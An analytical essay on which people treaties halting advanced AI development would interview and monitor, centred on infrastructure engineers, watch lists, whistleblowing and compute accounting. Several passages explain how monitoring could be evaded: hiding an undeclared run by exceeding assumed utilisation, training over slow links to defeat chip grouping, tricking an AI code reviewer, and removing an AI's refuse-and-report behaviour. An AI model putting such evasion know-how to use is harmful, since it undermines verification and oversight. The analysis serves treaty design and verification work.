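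They also pointed to the early nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and British scientists had worked on the project, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, and Britain not until 1952. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge of the design.

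People can rediscover a skill fairly quickly if each attempt takes little time and money, which helps reconcile the two accounts. An engineer can spin a centrifuge rotor, see it shake and try a different bearing the next day. Nuclear tests are rare and very expensive, so a weapons designer needs many years, and experienced colleagues, to develop the same confidence.

AI development includes both kinds of work. Writing GPU kernels resembles building centrifuges because a programmer can test each attempt in seconds. Keeping a long training run stable is more like weapons design, since attempts are expensive and a mistake may not show up for weeks.

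If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, an agreement that stopped large training runs would also gradually weaken this skill, because nobody could practise it. It is hard to say how fast that would happen, because the records of past runs would remain and AI systems could help newcomers interpret them.

### Paying experts to stay in civilian work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons experts would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the Moscow-based International Science and Technology Center, which began funding projects in 1994. It paid former weapons experts to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked.

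The founding agreement defined these experts as "weapons scientists and engineers", particularly those with knowledge of weapons of mass destruction or missiles. It did not mention technicians, although projects could employ them. By Kemp's description, technicians would greatly outnumber engineers in a small centrifuge project, so a programme that focused on senior experts could miss most of the workforce. The center reached tens of thousands of people over the next two decades, but nobody can know how many of them would otherwise have worked for another country's weapons programme.

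The center gave experts a reason to stay in civilian work, the kind of policy Kemp favours. Copying it for AI would be much more expensive. Many Soviet experts were going unpaid in the early 1990s, so a modest grant could make a large difference. The best infrastructure engineers in China now earn millions of yuan a year. An agreement that closed the leading labs would lower those salaries, so a fund could offer less. But the fund would have to be ready before the engineers began looking for other work.

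### Where the comparison with AI fails

Someone who steals a centrifuge drawing still has to build the machine, which takes precisely made parts and many trials. Software needs no manufacturing, and a copied program works as well as the original on the same hardware. Ding's files mostly described systems, so they had some of the limitations of a drawing. DeepSeek has since published working code for several of the same problems, such as communication between GPUs. A small project today would probably find those free libraries more useful than Ding's 14,000 pages.

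Kemp's argument against relying on export controls depends on many countries being able to make a simple centrifuge from ordinary materials. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, however, and a large training cluster needs thousands of them and far more power than one diesel generator can supply. The spread of centrifuges therefore suggests that efforts to keep engineering knowledge secret may fail, but it is weak evidence against controlling chips.

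AI engineering also goes out of date much faster than centrifuge design. Kemp points out that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has hardly changed while countries' industrial abilities have grown, so a centrifuge design from 1960 is still dangerous. Much of the code that DeepSeek tuned for its H800s lost its value within two years, as new chips and libraries arrived. A covert project with old chips could keep using the old code, but one that obtained newer chips would need newer software or engineers who could adapt the old code.

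## Proposed treaties: which people would be interviewed and monitored

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal for halting advanced AI development. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote the draft treaty in 2025. It provides for interviews with "researchers who have previously worked in restricted research topics" or who now work in neighbouring fields, and for tracking where those researchers work. It also lets the United States and China place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations. These provisions don't mention infrastructure engineers like Linwei Ding. Inspectors might never have spoken to him, because they could question such engineers only if their work counted as restricted research or came close to it.

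### Which engineering work the draft would restrict

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility. The draft lets companies keep running existing models, so they would still employ engineers to serve those models.

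Article VIII adds limits on research into training methods that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop them. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities and better ways of designing or making AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or let anyone in their territory carry it out.

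The legal position of infrastructure engineers depends on what "computational resources" means, which the draft doesn't define. If it means FLOP, a faster kernel is unrestricted, because it performs the same operations in less time. The drafters' commentary supports this reading, describing the aim as stopping progress "even when holding the amount of training FLOP constant". If it means GPU-hours, DeepSeek's engineering may well be restricted, since it probably halved V3's training bill. Inspectors would then have to decide how large a reduction counts as dramatic. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, halving the bill equals about seven and a half months of progress, and the 15% to 21% that other teams gained from 8-bit training equals two months at most.

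Another, much broader passage in the commentary would extend the prohibition to all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train, and to advances in the algorithms for running them. An inspector who followed it could object to work on making chatbots cheaper, which is what most of China's best-paid infrastructure engineers do.

The table applies the draft to several kinds of work. The answers are interpretations, since the technical body would set the real boundaries.

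| Work | Restricted research? | Needs prior approval for use in a monitored run? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tuning of a cluster | No | No |
| Faster communication kernel, same arithmetic | Only if "resources" means GPU-hours | Unclear |
| New pipeline schedule, such as DualPipe | Only if "resources" means GPU-hours | Yes |
| New FP8 training recipe | Probably not, because the saving is small | Probably |
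| Much sparser mixture-of-experts design | Yes, if it saves enough operations | Yes |
| Training across distant sites over slow links | Yes | Yes |

The last column follows from a separate rule. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and the drafters' definition of a technique includes "parallelism strategies" along with architectures, optimisers and ways of selecting data. Someone could therefore lawfully invent a schedule like DualPipe but still need permission to train with it. The drafters also count an 8-bit operation as a full operation towards the limits, so a developer can't stay below them by switching to FP8.

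Training over slow links is the clearest case of systems engineering that the draft would restrict, because some verification methods depend on such training being hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128. Links within each group would be fast, but links out of it would be fast enough only for conversation text and far too slow for gradients. The chips could then serve a model but not join a large training run. An engineer who found a way to train over such links would defeat this safeguard. DeepSeek's communication kernels addressed a different problem, using the full speed of fast links, but many of the same people could probably work on both.

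### How good engineering could help a violator hide

Engineering that the draft permits could still make a secret training run easier. The drafters calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit at peak speed. Real clusters run below peak speed, so the table also gives the times at 40% utilisation and at 20%, the bottom of the usual range.

| Hidden H100s | At peak speed | At 20% | At 40% |
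|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 585 days | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 6 days | 3 days |

With 1,000 hidden GPUs, good engineers would save the project about a month. Whether that matters depends on how quickly inspectors find the chips. The drafters want authorities to locate all clusters above 1,000 H100s within ten days of the treaty's start, and all those above 100 within a hundred days. If authorities met these deadlines, even well-tuned runs would be too slow to reach the limit before the chips were found. A cluster that stayed hidden for years would reach it even with mediocre engineers.

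A skilled team has a better opportunity inside a data centre that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how many operations a data centre could have performed and check that its declared work accounts for all of them. The estimate depends on assumed utilisation. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s and the inspectors assume 30% utilisation, but its engineers actually reach 40%. Over 30 days the difference is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for an undeclared run two and a half times the size of the limit, which inspectors would not detect by this method.

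Baker and colleagues would deal with this by assuming a utilisation close to the best anyone can achieve, and by helping honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. Inspectors would need their own performance engineers to determine that figure. Baker and colleagues also expect that fooling monitoring software would take researchers and engineers, possibly including some with low-level expertise. A violator would probably need hardware security researchers to tamper with the hardware itself. One academic they interviewed estimated that there are 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States, counting graduate students, and another estimated 200 or more in Europe. Inspectors could plausibly approach most of them.

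### Estimates of how many people matter

The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the people credited on six models: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough detail.

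Author lists are a rough guide to people's skills. DeepSeek's list has 199 names, but press reports from about the same time put the company's staff at 140 or fewer. The lists also mix scientists with engineers, so the figure of 5,000 already includes infrastructure engineers at the labs, although the draft's articles refer only to researchers.

The draft also mentions a much smaller critical group, probably in the hundreds. The evidence is a remark by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. In August 2025, Heath asked him how many people in the world could plan and train a leading model (*Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*). Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 with a very large computing budget, and thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team with enough of those 150.

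This is one employer's guess about whom to trust with money, not a count of who could do the work. Luan also explained why the group doesn't divide neatly into occupations. Someone who makes a model run faster can interfere with a colleague's work on pre-training or reinforcement learning, often in unpredictable ways, so a team needs people who understand the whole process. Some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and Luan said newcomers from physics or quantitative finance could contribute very quickly if they worked with a few veterans. A list of 650 names would therefore need constant additions.

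| Group | Draft's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced models | hundreds | Luan's remark |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 | author lists |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | total staff of ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions | users of Hugging Face, students of an online course |

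The million includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, many of whom make phones. The drafters think only a few thousand of these employees may be crucial researchers.

### What inspectors could learn from people

Scher later catalogued 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, twelve for supervising organisations that declare themselves, five for checking what chips are doing, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranked the mechanisms in each group by priority. Among the eight for uncovering secret projects, interviews rank fourth, after whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering, and polygraphs rank seventh. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

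Scher's first choice for declared organisations is to have an AI system review all their code and report only possible violations. The review would cover both kernels and research code, so nobody would have to decide in advance which occupation to watch. But inspectors would need proof that the organisation had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

Baker and colleagues propose a way for inspectors to talk to employees whom a government wants to silence. Because cameras or tampered computers could expose someone who reported a violation online, the employer would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. All visits would last equally long so that the employer couldn't identify the whistleblower. During these visits, employees could read what their employer had declared about their work and point out errors, even if they didn't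 already know about a violation. For example, an engineer who had spent March repairing a network of 4,000 GPUs would notice if the declaration for March listed 2,000.

A violator could still defeat the scheme by telling each person about only one part of the project, and Baker and colleagues consider the reliability of all such methods unclear. Some companies also have far too many employees for regular visits. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000.

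### Three possible watch lists

A watch list would target the minority who might break the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut total effort on advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but admits that this is speculative. For a staff of 5,000, that would leave the effort of 50 to 500 people, still more than the 14 whom DeepSeek credits for its best-known infrastructure code.

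The narrowest list would contain only research scientists. A broader one would add the infrastructure engineers at AI labs. DeepSeek's 14 credited programmers are 7% of V3's authors, and a typical start-up's infrastructure team of twenty would equal 12% of Kimi K2's authors. At those rates, the 5,000 technical staff include roughly 350 to 600 infrastructure engineers, and perhaps more, since code credits leave out people who run clusters. The widest list would also include specialists at chip makers, cloud companies and trading firms, and people who write open-source GPU code. Nobody has counted them, so the calculation below assumes a total of 50,000.

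Suppose a secret project employs 30 people. Twelve are known research scientists, eight are infrastructure engineers from AI labs, six come from the wider industries, and four are newcomers who are not on any list. All of them have prepared for interviews, so each has only a 5% chance of revealing the project. Interviewers wrongly suspect 2% of innocent people, and one team can interview 400 people a year.

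| Watch list | People | Project members on it | Chance of exposing the project | Innocent people under suspicion | Interview teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 4,500 | 12 | 46% | 90 | 11 |
| Scientists and lab infrastructure engineers | 5,000 | 20 | 64% | 100 | 13 |
| Extended list | 50,000 | 26 | 74% | 1,000 | 125 |

Adding the labs' engineers raises the chance of success by 18 percentage points and casts suspicion on ten more innocent people. The wider list adds only 10 points and casts suspicion on 900 more people. These figures depend on the made-up project, and the chances would be lower if one good coach had prepared everybody. But adding the engineers lengthens the list only slightly, so it would be worthwhile even if they made up a smaller part of the project.

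Another weakness of a list of scientists is that a violator may not need any new research. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the architectures of V3 and Kimi K2, and training either model again would break the 10²⁴ limit. A project that did so would need chips, data and people who can keep a cluster running, but it could do without recruiting any well-known scientists.

Scientists are still the right people to ask about new methods. They are also harder to replace with AI systems, which are weaker at choosing what to try than at speeding up a kernel. But their answers would be hard to check, because a scientist can test many ideas on a few machines. Inspectors would mostly be asking what someone had been thinking about, which makes this the part of the proposal that comes closest to policing thought. The drafters accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

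Infrastructure engineers can answer questions about physical things, such as how many chips they worked with and for how long. But they are easier to replace. A project that couldn't hire a lab's kernel engineers could use DeepSeek's free libraries, have an AI system write the missing code, and recruit cluster operators from a cloud company. Scher's definition of a high-risk researcher could include engineers, because it covers people with relevant expertise as well as those whose lawful work resembles restricted research.

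The extended list would cover more of these substitutes, but it would be harder to enforce and easier to abuse. Many infrastructure engineers used to work on databases or search engines and could return to such jobs after a halt. Inspectors would then be monitoring people in ordinary careers. Open-source programmers may use pseudonyms, and trading firms guard their code and would resist interviews. Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and a register of tens of thousands of capable programmers would make such misuse tempting.

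For the chip industry, the drafters suggest watching companies instead of individuals, since a few rogue engineers could not make advanced chips without many suppliers. The same approach could work for cloud companies. A provider could report any customer who rents a large cluster, and inspectors would learn more from those reports than from interviewing all the provider's engineers. Watching companies wouldn't work for open-source authors, who have no employer for inspectors to supervise. Inspectors could follow the published code more easily than the people who write it.

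### Engineers as witnesses

Inspectors might learn more from infrastructure engineers by treating them as witnesses than as suspects. To calculate the size of a training run, inspectors need the number of chips, the number of days and the utilisation. The engineers who ran the cluster would know all three, while a research scientist might not know any of them precisely. Inspectors could then check the engineers' answers against electricity bills and chip sales.

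The draft makes some use of such people in its plan for finding chips, but not in its articles on research. The plan proposes interviews with data-centre operators, heating and ventilation technicians, and hardware vendors. The drafters rate interviews as very useful to a government looking for clusters of 100 or more H100s in its own country, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors. They rate whistleblowers as most useful to foreign inspectors. This makes sense if the government is hiding the chips, because it can coach the people inspectors interview but can't easily coach someone who decides to defect.

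Baker and colleagues' list of people who would know about an undeclared cluster includes researchers and officials, but also construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and employees in finance and procurement. Few of these people have a scarce skill. A highly skilled engineer who writes a communication kernel may know less about the cluster than any of them, because a manager could provide a specification and a few GPUs for testing without mentioning the cluster. It would be much harder to hide the cluster from the people who schedule jobs, replace faulty cards and investigate crashes.

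Threatening engineers with prison could backfire, because inspectors need their testimony and fear of prosecution gives them a good reason to say nothing. To make talking safer, the draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reports, forbid retaliation by employers and governments, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Engineers who had helped with a banned run would probably also want a promise of immunity, especially while the line between tuning and restricted research remained unclear.

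### Controls that already exist

Governments already restrict what some of these people may share and where they may go. The American rule on "deemed exports", which the drafters cite as a precedent, requires a company to get an export licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States. The rule covers information, regardless of the holder's job. But it is meant to keep technology from foreigners and doesn't stop an American company from using it.

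China has begun to control people directly by limiting their foreign travel. *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in 2026. Officials have reportedly now extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. It isn't a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects. Such limits used to apply mainly to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some prominent academics.

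The evidence is firmer for a wider set of rules, which the Chinese government published in July and brought into force on 15 September. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that officials can stop citizens from leaving if they consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. According to the Japanese news agency Kyodo, as summarised by the Thai site RYT9 in *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง* (2026), the targets are executives and engineers of technology companies, including Chinese citizens employed by foreign firms. How officials will enforce the rules is still unclear.

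If these reports are right, the Chinese government already has some kind of list of important AI staff, and engineers are on it. The list could help with a treaty by showing the government whom to bring to an interview. But the government made it to keep knowledge in the country, and the travel controls it uses for that purpose would also hinder whistleblowers. An engineer whose family needs permission to travel can't count on being able to accept an offer of asylum. The draft counts restricting a whistleblower's movement as forbidden retaliation, so China would have to change how it uses these controls to comply. Baker and colleagues' scheme avoids part of the problem by having inspectors meet employees close to their workplace.

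### If AI systems do the research

All three watch lists are based on the assumption that a secret project needs skilled people, which would no longer be true once AI systems could do the research. Scher points out that AI models are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, especially models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

Inspectors would then have to watch the AI systems, which Scher thinks would raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. They could scan what users ask a model to do, allow chips to run only approved models, or check training code for unfamiliar methods. These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about, so Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

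Baker and colleagues expect that humans may still lead the organisations, build and maintain the data centres, and oversee how companies use their models. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could train a model without that behaviour or remove it later, but someone would have to do that work, which would give inspectors another person to interview.
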